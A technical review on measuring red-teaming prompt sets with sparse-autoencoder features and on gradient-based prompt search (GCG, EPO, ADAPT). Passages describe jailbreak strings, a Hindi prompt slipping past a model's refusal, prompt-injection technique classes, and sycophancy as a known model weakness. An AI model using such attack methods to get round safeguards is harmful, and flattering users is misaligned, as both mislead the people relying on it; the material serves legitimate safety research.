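The method was used mostly on model responses. On 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in the question 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. LLaVA-Next, a model developed from Vicuna, inserted stray phrases about "nobody" or "everybody" that Vicuna did not. When a system prompt told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, its answers to coding problems showed structured reasoning 19 percentage points more often. Comparing several models this way used 3.5 million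 language-model tokens, while methods that asked a language model to find the differences directly used more than 25 million.

In one case study, Jiang and colleagues examined a sample of 10,000 training examples for Tulu-3, an open chat model. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts occurred together with a feature for "hope" in the responses, because many of the mathematics answers ended with the stock phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned the phrase. It used the phrase most often when a problem had several parts and a named character, and sometimes even in coding problems. The habit is harmless, but the method found it without anyone naming it in advance, which an undirected red-teaming signal would also have to do.

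The choice of dictionary is a serious limitation for red-teaming. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 features had labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features before release, and a red-teamer would most want to count those.

### Feature Activation Coverage

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, turned dictionary features into a coverage criterion for training data. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on the middle layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. It keeps the 20 strongest features for each token, and training took about 4.4 hours on four high-end graphics processors. They then compared a dataset with a larger reference collection in five steps:

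1. They run both collections through the model and the autoencoder and record each feature's highest strength in each text, ignoring the fixed tokens of the chat format.
2. GPT-4o mini reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, summarises what they share and rates its relevance to the task as "yes", "probably", "maybe" or "no". Features rated "no" drop out.
3. The relevant features that the reference collection activates and the dataset does not are the missing features.
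4. For each missing feature, a language model writes a few texts from the summary. The researchers keep the text that activates the feature most strongly and the one that activates it least.
5. The language model sees this pair as a good and a bad example and writes more texts. The researchers keep those that activate the feature above a threshold $\delta$.

The criterion, Feature Activation Coverage, is

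$$FAC=\frac{|F_{gen}|}{|F_{ref}|}$$

where $F_{ref}$ is the set of relevant features that exceed $\delta$ on at least one reference text and $F_{gen}$ is the same set for the generated data. For toxicity detection, the reference collection was 8,637 texts from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations that includes attempts to provoke a chat model. The procedure found 214 missing features and produced 200 new examples.

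With $\delta$ at zero, the new data activated 175 of the 214 missing features (81.8%) when the generator was given the good and bad examples in step 5, compared with 69.6% when it worked from the summary alone. These percentages measure how well the generator hit its targets, not what share of all the relevant concepts in the reference collection the finished dataset contains.

### Results on toxicity detection

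Li and colleagues used the new examples to train a classifier, built on the same LLaMA model, that recognises toxic user queries. They tested it on 2,853 real queries, of which people had marked 7.3% as toxic. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and about 7% for guessing. The table compares their method with the starting data alone, the full human-labelled dataset, and three other ways of generating the same number of examples. They used two set-ups, training either small add-on weights throughout the network or only the final classifying layer.

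| Training data | Add-on weights throughout | Final layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data | 38.97 ± 2.74 | 38.97 ± 2.74 |
| Full human-labelled dataset | 49.59 ± 2.29 | 44.31 ± 1.14 |
| Evol-Instruct | 49.47 ± 3.35 | 45.07 ± 0.96 |
| Prismatic Synthesis | 52.11 ± 6.36 | 45.43 ± 0.88 |
| SynAlign | 58.83 ± 3.80 | 42.68 ± 0.48 |
| Missing features | 62.60 ± 4.41 | 49.12 ± 0.49 |

Examples built from missing features gave the best result in both set-ups. The 3.8-point lead over SynAlign in the middle column is smaller than the spread of either method, so the right-hand column is better evidence. The starting data has identical scores and spreads in both columns, which two different training set-ups would almost never produce. At least one column therefore lacks a proper baseline, and the headline gain of 23.6 points may come partly from training more of the network.

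Li and colleagues also varied what guided the generator:

| What the new examples targeted | Score |
|---|---|
| Under-represented clusters of hidden states | 45.57 |
| Random dictionary features | 50.61 |
| Missing relevant features | 62.60 |

Dictionary features worked better than clusters of hidden states. But the random features used for comparison were neither selected for relevance nor known to be missing from the data, so that comparison can't separate the effect of relevance from the effect of filling gaps. A control that targeted relevant features already present in the data would show whether filling gaps matters or whether any relevant text would work as well.

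An experiment with a fixed number of examples comes closer to isolating the effect of coverage. The researchers generated examples for 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the missing features, keeping the total at 200 examples, and the score rose with each step. The score also rose when they wrote one example per feature, and adding more examples without covering more features helped only a little. With only the final layer trained, going from 30% to all of the features raised the score from 45.6 to 49.1. In this task at least, covering more features helped more than adding examples of the same ones.

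The most quoted figure, a correlation of 0.95 between coverage and classifier score, is less convincing because the main comparison includes only ten data points, each a whole training set. One of the ten is the method's own data, which the researchers built to score highly on coverage. Measures of text diversity did worse on the same comparison, with correlations of −0.58 for the variety of individual words and 0.57 for the evenness of word pairs.

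Data built from LLaMA's missing features also raised the scores of classifiers based on other models, from 27.7 to 47.2 for Mistral-7B and from 51.4 to 68.2 for Qwen2-7B. For the Qwen classifier, LLaMA's features worked better than Qwen's own by 1.6 to 5.1 points. If this also held for red-teaming, a tester could measure prompts for a closed model with an open model's dictionary, and there would be less reason to read the target's own activations.

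All of these experiments concern training data. Li and colleagues never used feature coverage to search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Many of the generated texts look like red-team prompts, such as a request for advice on stealing from a neighbour, but the researchers used them only as labelled examples for the classifier and did not test whether a chat model would comply with them.

### Equal text diversity, different safety features

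Dictionary features could pick up differences between prompt sets that a measure of text diversity misses. In a made-up example, two sets of three prompts ask about crimes in the same three settings. The sentence encoder responds only to the setting, so a measure based on it would rate the two sets as equally diverse. The dictionary has a feature for each type of crime, so it could show whether one set covers more types than the other.

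| Prompt | Sentence embedding | Theft | Laundering | Sabotage | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, stealing from a bank | (1, 0, 0) | 4.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2, stealing a car | (0, 1, 0) | 3.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3, stealing a parcel | (0, 0, 1) | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1, laundering money through a bank | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2, sabotaging a car | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 0 |
| B3, posting a threatening letter | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |

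Within each set, the sentence embeddings are all at right angles to each other, so both sets have an average cosine distance of 1. Both also score 1 on geometric diversity, which Aghababaeyan and colleagues used for images. But set A covers one of the four safety features and set B covers three. A real encoder would also respond to the type of crime, so an exact tie is unlikely, but sets with similar diversity scores can still differ in the safety features they cover.

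If someone had labelled the prompts by type of crime, counting the types would separate the sets just as well. The dictionary is useful if it saves the labelling or separates prompts that people would have put in the same category. Neither coverage score shows which set exposes more failures, because the target might refuse everything in set B and answer one of the requests in set A.

### Choosing the denominator

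A coverage percentage also depends on which features count towards the total. Suppose the toy dictionary has ten features: the four crimes, the three settings, and one each for cooking, Welsh and poetry. The table gives the coverage of the two sets, and of set A with a Welsh recipe added.

| Features in the total | Set A | Set B | Set A plus a Welsh recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 40% | 60% | 60% |
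| Only theft and laundering, the crimes in a reference collection | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All four crimes | 25% | 75% | 25% |

If the score counts all features, adding a recipe to a safety test raises its score as much as adding two more types of crime. Real dictionaries have the same problem. One feature in the dictionary of Li and colleagues responds to the word "According", and another to dates. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge which features were relevant to each of ten ordinary benchmarks. The relevant features made up between 4.9% and 34.5% of a Llama dictionary with over 45,000 features, and between 8.2% and 53.1% of a Gemma dictionary with over 16,000. If 5% of a dictionary's features concerned safety, a prompt set that activated all of them and nothing else would score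 5%.

Restricting the total to relevant features in a reference collection, as Li and colleagues do, removes the recipes. But the score then depends on the collection, much as RACC's scores depend on its calibration prompts. In the toy case, the reference contains no sabotage or threats, so covering them doesn't raise set B's score. The published formula, taken literally, would give set B 150%, because it doesn't limit the numerator to features found in the reference.

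The relevance labels add more uncertainty. Two people checked the features that GPT-4o mini had marked as relevant to toxicity, and both agreed with the label for 84% of them. When Li and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, the new list of missing features had a Jaccard similarity of 0.67 with the original. The classifier's score fell by 2.9 points, so errors of this size matter little for generating training data. They matter more for grading prompt sets, since two testers with slightly different labels could report different gaps in the same set. Coverage also depends heavily on the activation threshold $\delta$, as it does for neuron coverage. Raising $\delta$ from 0 to 1 reduced the reported coverage from 81.8% to 45.8%.

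A third option is a fixed list of safety features. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compiled one for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, with 1,758 features covering pornography, politics, violence and terror. They paired queries about a concept with rewrites that removed the concept and changed as little else as possible. Like the matched wording that Xu and colleagues used, this pairing helps to exclude features that respond to phrasing. They kept features whose precision and recall both exceeded set thresholds. For example, a feature active on 40 of 100 original queries and 10 of the rewrites has a precision of 40/50 = 80% and a recall of 40/100 = 40%. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature.

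The number of safety features depends heavily on how the researchers train the autoencoder. At one layer of the model, with a dictionary of 20,480 features each time, they varied only how many features each token could activate:

| Features active per token | Safety features found |
|---|---|
| 20 | 366 |
| 200 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

The model was the same throughout, so none of these totals is the true number of safety concepts in it. Some of the extra features in a richer dictionary come from splitting concepts more finely, for example into adult websites, their web addresses and their content tags. A plain percentage of features covered therefore gives more weight to the concepts that the dictionary splits most. If a list had 90 features for pornography and 10 for terror, a prompt set that covered half of the first group and none of the second would score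 45%. Averaging the percentages for the two areas would give 25%, which better reflects that one area is missing entirely.

The explanations are approximate too. For the dictionary with 1,160 safety features, the activations that a language model predicted from the explanations had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the real ones. The list also leaves out privacy leaks, models that copy themselves and deceptive behaviour, which Weng and colleagues name as areas still to add. A dictionary may not contain features for these risks, because, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out, autoencoders recover concepts less reliably when they are rare in the training data.

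### Harm that the model does not recognise

A case study by Weng and colleagues raises a more basic problem for counting safety features. They traced an English request involving child sexual exploitation through the model's layers. Features for the words became active first, then features for exploitation, and the model refused. With a Hindi prompt, the exploitation features were weak or absent, and the model did not respond safely. They concluded that the model had not understood the concept in Hindi.

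A coverage score based on safety features would give the English prompt more credit, although only the Hindi one exposed a failure. The score rewards prompts whose harm the model detects, and detection often leads to refusal. Prompts that succeed because the model doesn't detect the harm may add nothing to the score. This is a case study of a small model, and other jailbreaks may instead override the refusal after the model detects the harm. Still, higher safety-feature coverage could sometimes accompany fewer failures. A tester could look for harmful prompts that the target doesn't detect by comparing its features with those of a stronger reader model and examining the prompts where only the reader detects harm.

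### The missing comparison with failures

In the work closest to a test of this idea, Bohacek and colleagues measured how strongly ten benchmarks activated each feature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which takes little compute compared with running the benchmarks. They found 314 features, about 1% of the dictionary, that the whole suite missed. Several concerned law or the way an assistant discusses itself. One of the least covered features was about keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role-play, which a red-teamer might well want to test.

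They also linked features to performance, with a score for each feature $c$ on each benchmark:

$$\chi_c=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's mark on question $i$, from 0 to 1, and $s_{c,i}$ is the feature's average strength over the question's tokens. The method found weaknesses that other researchers had already documented, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A red-teamer could replace the mark with 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a refusal. If a feature had strengths of 3, 1 and 0 on three prompts, and the first and third drew unsafe answers, its score would be 3/4 = 75%. These scores would show which concepts accompany failures in prompts that testers already have, but not that a prompt set covering more features finds more failures.

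Red-teaming tools report coverage by counting categories that people or language models have defined. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tests AI agents and counts the combinations of risk category and attack strategy that its prompts reach. *AutoPI* (2026) groups prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, into classes of technique. It argues that testers should report coverage beside the attack success rate, because one working technique is enough to break a system. It also cites a result in which training a model on attacks clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. This is evidence that variety of technique matters when developers train defences, but the result doesn't involve internal features.

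The missing experiment would test whether a red-team prompt set's coverage of the target model's own features predicts the failures it exposes. A researcher could judge the target's answers to a large pool of prompts once, then draw many suites matched for size and total length, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did with images. The researcher would then compare how well feature coverage, category counts and sentence-embedding diversity predict the number of distinct failures in each suite. The pool would need a fairly high attack success rate so that each suite contained more than a handful of failures.

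## How complete and stable a feature dictionary is

Testers can take a percentage such as Feature Activation Coverage at face value only if the dictionary contains every relevant concept and retraining the autoencoder would produce the same dictionary. Current dictionaries meet neither condition.

### Concepts without a feature

The best-known test of completeness is in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), where Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To check whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept, they gave the model a phrase naming the concept and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation described the concept. The model could list every London borough, but only about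 60% of the boroughs had a feature in the largest dictionary.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it occurs in text. Chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had a 50% chance of having their own feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that still become active after training). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so a concept needed to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to have that chance. If the same rule held for the 65,536-feature dictionary of Li and colleagues, the threshold would be about once in 65,000 tokens. Many subjects that worry red-teamers, such as a particular toxin, are much rarer than that in ordinary text.

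A concept without its own feature can still be represented by a combination of broader features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, the features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. If earlier prompts about Chicago and Ithaca have activated those two features, a prompt about New York City adds no coverage, as with the clown in DeepXplore.

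Unused features make a coverage score too low. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. A score that counted every feature could hardly exceed 35%, however varied the prompts were.

### The unexplained part of the hidden state

A dictionary's reconstruction $\hat h$ of a hidden state $h$ leaves a residual, $h-\hat h$. Researchers usually report its size as explained variance:

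$$EV=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues scored at least 0.65. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that researchers use the name "dark matter" for several measures of the residual, so published figures are not always comparable. It attributes the residual partly to structure that a sparse dictionary represents poorly and partly to training errors.

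*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that much of the residual is systematic, so testers can't ignore it as random noise. In published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, a linear function of the hidden state explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the dictionary. This suggests that dictionaries consistently omit certain directions. Larger dictionaries also mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones, so if one dictionary describes a prompt badly, a larger one probably will too.

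The part of the activations that a dictionary omits may matter for jailbreaks. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced the hidden states at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, then tried attack strings optimised against the unmodified model. On Gemma 2 9B, 0.9% of the attacks succeeded when the autoencoder kept about 11 features per token, and 21.2% succeeded when it kept about 310. The attacks may have relied on information that the sparser reconstructions lost, and counting active features would then miss that information. But such strings are fragile, and other disturbances of the same size might have stopped them just as well.

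Dictionaries also fit unfamiliar text less well. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must meet. Real dictionaries met these conditions on their training data but violated them more often as the test data became less similar to it. Red-team prompts, with their elaborate templates and odd character strings, often differ greatly from the web text researchers usually train dictionaries on.

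### Splitting and recombination

A "San Francisco" feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary became two features in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones.

Splitting one feature into several can change which of two prompt sets has the higher coverage score. For example, a made-up dictionary has ten features: weapons, fraud, theft, hacking, drugs, harassment, forgery, stalking, arson and self-harm. Prompt set P covers the first five, and prompt set Q covers six (fraud, theft, harassment, forgery, stalking and arson). A second dictionary is identical except that it splits weapons into firearms, knives, explosives and poisons, for a total of thirteen features. Q still covers six features, while P covers eight if its weapons prompts include all four types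 and five if they include only firearms.

| Dictionary | P, all four types of weapon | P, firearms only | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Weapons split into four | 8 of 13 (62%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |

The prompts are the same in both rows, but Q's score falls by 14 percentage points. P's score rises or falls depending on how varied its weapons prompts are, and P overtakes Q if they include all four types.

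Larger dictionaries can also merge features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small dictionary with three features for colours and three for shapes. A larger one may have nine features, one for each combination, because using one "blue square" feature is sparser than using "blue" and "square" together. Three prompts about a red circle, a green square and a blue triangle would cover all six features in the small dictionary but only three of the nine in the large one.

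Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features, both trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Of the larger dictionary's features, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smaller one, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding unmatched features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information. Other features in large dictionaries combined several concepts. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary, it split an "Einstein" feature into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. They concluded that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of features. They studied only two language models and no dictionary as large as Anthropic's.

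### Absorption and redundancy

Absorption occurs when a general feature stays inactive on examples it should cover because a more specific feature already represents them. Suppose a dictionary has a "dog" feature with direction (1, 0) and a feature for what distinguishes labradors from other dogs, with direction (0, 1). A token about a labrador has the hidden state (1, 1), so both features are active at strength 1 and the sparsity penalty is $2\alpha$. If the second feature instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it reconstructs the token alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of $1.41\alpha$. Training therefore favours a "labrador" feature that includes the dog direction and a "dog" feature that responds to every breed except labradors. This agrees with one of Dorrell's conditions, that an optimal dictionary has no feature that is active only when another one is.

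In a safety dictionary, a "grenade" feature could absorb part of a "weapons" feature in the same way. A prompt set entirely about grenades would then leave "weapons" uncovered, and a list of gaps would include "weapons" as a topic needing more prompts.

Absorption and splitting may get worse as dictionaries grow. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features on Qwen3 models. They replaced attention-layer outputs with reconstructions and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The larger dictionary gave less stable results with the same number of active features per token, and the researchers suggest splitting and absorption as possible causes.

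Dictionaries can also contain near-duplicate features. Pan, Wang and Lei found in *Beyond Sparsity* that learned feature sets are often significantly redundant and that the usual quality measures do not detect this redundancy. If two of ten equally weighted features respond to the same fraud requests and the other eight each respond to a different crime, fraud makes up 20% of the coverage score and every other crime 10%.

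### Different features from different training runs

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed when training a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Researchers usually count two features as the same when the cosine similarity of their directions exceeds 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses a stricter count, which requires a feature's encoder and decoder directions to both match those of the same feature in the other run.

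In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the others contained a match. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in about 75%. The table compares four types of autoencoder with similar numbers of active features per token.

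| Type | How it limits active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Penalty on total strength | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | Keeps the 64 strongest | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | Trains for several limits at once | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Basic ReLU autoencoders are the most reproducible but leave the most activation unexplained, so a tester who wants a fixed list of features has to accept a less complete one. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of TopK features were still unstable.

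At these match rates, a list of gaps would change from one run to the next. If 75% of the 214 missing features that Li and colleagues found had a match in a second run, about 50 would be unmatched. At the 30% rate that Paulo and Belrose measured, about 150 would be. The actual number depends on the dictionary. The unmatched share could be higher among missing features than across the whole dictionary, because unstable features are active less often than stable ones and concepts missing from a dataset tend to be rare.

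A feature can have a readable label without reflecting anything the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic explanations of the resulting features could still score well. But few of those features reappeared across seeds.

The instability is less serious than it looks from the raw percentages. Unstable features mostly respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Switching off a random group of unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than switching off a random group of stable features a quarter of the size. The unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of hidden-state space, so each run seems to divide that region differently.

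*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains why separate training runs can produce different dictionaries. The training problem does not have a unique solution without extra conditions, such as a limit on how similar the feature directions can be. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a separate calculation of the feature strengths for each hidden state, and reports much more consistent dictionaries for language and vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and kept those most likely to reappear, with almost no loss of explained variance. A reproducible dictionary can still be incomplete, because every run may miss the same concepts, such as particular London boroughs.

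### Paraphrases, wrappers and small edits

A feature's sensitivity is the share of passages about its concept that activate it, which Weng and colleagues reported as recall. It can't be determined from the feature's label. If a "fraud" feature has a sensitivity of 40%, a single fraud prompt has a 60% chance of leaving fraud uncovered. Five independent prompts would leave it uncovered only 8% of the time ($0.6^5$), so a larger set would score higher simply because it contains more fraud prompts. But paraphrases of one prompt are not independent, and may all fail to activate the feature for the same reason. Translations can fail to activate it too, like the Hindi prompt that Weng and colleagues traced.

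Changing a prompt without changing its request can also affect feature strengths. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, made such variants of 1,000 English prompts, some by adding context or a format wrapper and others by making small edits to punctuation or words. In 27 dictionaries from eight language models, they looked for features whose strength changed in the same direction across several variants. Context and wrappers caused larger recurring changes than small edits in every dictionary. The selected features moved in the predicted direction on 95.2% of new variants, compared with 75.8% for randomly chosen features from the same pool.

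A search rewarded for feature coverage could therefore keep ten differently wrapped versions of one request as if they were ten different requests. Mei and Ma measured changes in how strongly features activate, but a coverage score changes only when a feature crosses the activation threshold, so the effect on coverage could be smaller.

Deliberate edits are a greater risk than accidental ones. Saiyed and colleagues cite work showing that small changes to an input can manipulate its features, which makes the features less reliable for monitoring. A search that tries to raise coverage looks for such changes, so it could find edits that activate a "fraud" feature even though the prompt doesn't ask about fraud.

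### Comparisons with simpler probes

A probe is a simple classifier, often a weighted sum, trained on labelled examples to recognise a concept in a model's activations. Its input can be dictionary features or the raw hidden state. In comparisons published in 2025, including one by Kantamneni and colleagues, probes that did not use a dictionary matched or beat those that did. One likely reason is that the hidden state contains the residual that the dictionary drops.

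This is a strong argument against dictionaries for a tester who already has labelled examples of a fault. A probe takes less compute and needs no autoencoder. The main reply is that a dictionary can help find faults that nobody has labelled. *Position* (2025) urges researchers to use sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, and a dictionary has already revealed a habit that nobody was looking for, Tulu-3's stock phrase.

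That reply fits red-teaming well, but it also makes completeness more important. A missing feature does little harm when a tester already knows what to look for, because a probe can replace it. In a search for unknown faults, nothing indicates that the feature is missing. Dictionaries can therefore suggest new tests, but they can't show that there is nothing left to test.

Later work also used features to explain a classifier's mistakes. Mei and Ma trained linear safety classifiers on the dictionary features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tried to predict which prompts the classifiers would misjudge after rewording. Predictions based only on the classifier's original margin had ROC-AUCs of 0.863 and 0.901. Adding the contributions of the features that changed most consistently raised these to 0.935 and 0.958. Because the classifiers used dictionary features, the result doesn't show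 that such classifiers are better than probes on the hidden state.

### Ranking prompt sets with a fixed dictionary

Despite these faults, a tester can still defend feature coverage as a way to compare prompt sets, because the dictionary only has to rank the sets correctly, even if the percentages themselves are not meaningful. If everyone uses the same dictionary, its gaps and duplicates affect every set, and many of the errors may cancel. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues give this some support, since the stable features account for most of the reconstruction and different runs cover much the same space.

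The errors won't cancel if they affect one set more than the other. In the ten-feature example, P and Q swap places because only P contains weapons prompts. A concept missing from the dictionary causes a similar problem, because a set that tests it thoroughly gets no credit for it. The defence is therefore most plausible for sets that differ across hundreds of features, and weakest for similar sets that differ in only a few subjects.

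Counting groups of similar features as one unit would help with splitting. If a tester merged the four weapons features, the scores would return to 50% and 60%. But grouping needs its own similarity threshold, and it would not undo recombination. If the basic colour and shape directions are at right angles, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the usual threshold of 0.7 would put them in separate groups.

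Researchers do not appear to have tested the defence directly, although a test would take little compute. They could draw about 50 prompt sets matched for size and length, and score each with dictionaries that differ in seed, size and type. Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings would show whether the order of the sets depends on the dictionary. Rewording every prompt and ranking the sets again would show whether the order depends on phrasing. The rankings would have to agree at about 0.84 to be as reliable as the coverage rankings of fuzzers that Madadi and colleagues compared. Even then, they could agree for a trivial reason, such as rewarding unusual formatting, so researchers would still need to check them against the distinct failures each set produces.

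## Prompt search rewarded by chosen internal signals

Gaps in a dictionary matter less to a tester who already knows which internal state to look for. The tester can ignore coverage and search for prompts that produce that state as strongly as possible. Researchers first did this to interpret image classifiers, adjusting a picture until it strongly activated a chosen neuron and then looking at the result. Text is harder to search this way because tokens can't change gradually, but several methods now work reasonably well. Red-teamers have adopted the idea, usually with a score for how strongly the target model recognises a request as harmful.

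### Trading activation against fluency

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, introduced Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). It builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack method that swaps one token at a time and uses gradients to choose candidates. GCG tends to produce gibberish, so EPO subtracts a penalty for improbable text:

$$L_\lambda(t)=f(t)-\lambda\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

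$f(t)$ is the activation of the chosen neuron, feature or direction on prompt $t$, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $p_i$ is a language model's probability for token $i$ given the tokens before it. The part in brackets is the prompt's cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text. Twelve-token stretches of ordinary training text have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 1 in 40. Thompson and colleagues regard anything below 6 as within the normal range.

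The weight $\lambda$ decides which prompt wins. The table uses two prompts that EPO found for one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open model.

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at $\lambda=0.1$ | Score at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly readable | 6.71 | 3.81 | 6.33 | 2.90 |
| Gibberish | 10.16 | 8.16 | 9.34 | 2.00 |

No single weight suits every feature, so EPO uses eight weights at once and keeps the best prompt for each. This produces prompts ranging from plain text with modest activation to gibberish with high activation.

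This neuron responds to phrases such as "for example". EPO's prompts showed that it also responds to misspellings of "example", which a person reading ordinary high-activation passages would rarely come across. At a cross-entropy of about 4, these prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the maximum in 500 million tokens of ordinary text.

The results depended heavily on the random starting prompt. Over 60 runs on the same neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so one failed run is poor evidence that no strong prompt exists. Below an activation of 5, the neuron responded to many things unrelated to examples. Thompson and colleagues warn that the strongest prompts may not represent what a neuron usually does.

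EPO also searched for prompts that push the hidden state along random directions. It beat the best passages in 100 million tokens of ordinary text when any text was allowed, but the ordinary passages did slightly better when cross-entropy had to be below 6. A tester who needs fluent prompts should therefore compare the search with a scan of existing text.

### Strong activation and readable text

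*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) turned this trade-off into a benchmark of 715 tasks. In 205 of them, a method must write text that strongly activates one feature of a sparse autoencoder. The baselines were GCG, EPO and GPT-4o. GPT-4o was given each feature's automatic description and the training examples that activate it most strongly, but not the model's internals. Graham and colleagues added two versions of EPO. EPO-Assist periodically asks GPT-4o to rewrite the current prompts, and EPO-Inpainting keeps the most activating tokens and has another language model fill in the rest.

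The table covers the 102 features from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and includes only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. An activation of 1 equals the feature's activation on its strongest known training example.

| Method | Average activation | Features with at least one output in range |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 101 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 101 |
| EPO | 3.11 | 101 |
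| GCG | 2.11 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 75 |

The gradient methods activated features much more strongly than GPT-4o did. One feature had a misleading published description. GPT-4o followed that description, while the EPO methods found that the feature mostly responded to the number "1". Directed search can therefore check the labels that a feature-coverage score depends on.

"In range" is a generous standard of fluency. At the upper limit, a cross-entropy of 9, the typical token has a probability of about 1 in 8,100, so the range admits text that few people would write. Cross-entropy does order texts sensibly. Five people rated 80 of the generated texts, and their ratings agreed closely with it (a rank correlation of 0.94).

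Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, questioned whether fluency helps when the aim is to understand a feature. Their method starts with a search that extends likely text, then refines several separate groups of prompts so that they don't all converge on one answer. Across 486 Gemma 2 2B features, it reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of them, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST, which uses no gradients, on 84.0%.

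GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of the features in this study, whereas EPO beat GCG on 92.4% in ContextBench. The two studies scored the prompts differently. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activation, even when the text was garbled, and took the best of six independent GCG prompts. Graham and colleagues discarded text outside the fluency range, which removed most of GCG's output.

When Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG, activation fell as the penalty grew. Three raters, one of them an author, then judged how clearly prompts for 60 features showed the feature's pattern. The penalty did not significantly change their ratings. For GCG without a penalty, activation correlated with the ratings at 0.645, so it accounted for about 42% of their variation. Prompts that activated a feature more than its strongest training example did were almost always recognisable.

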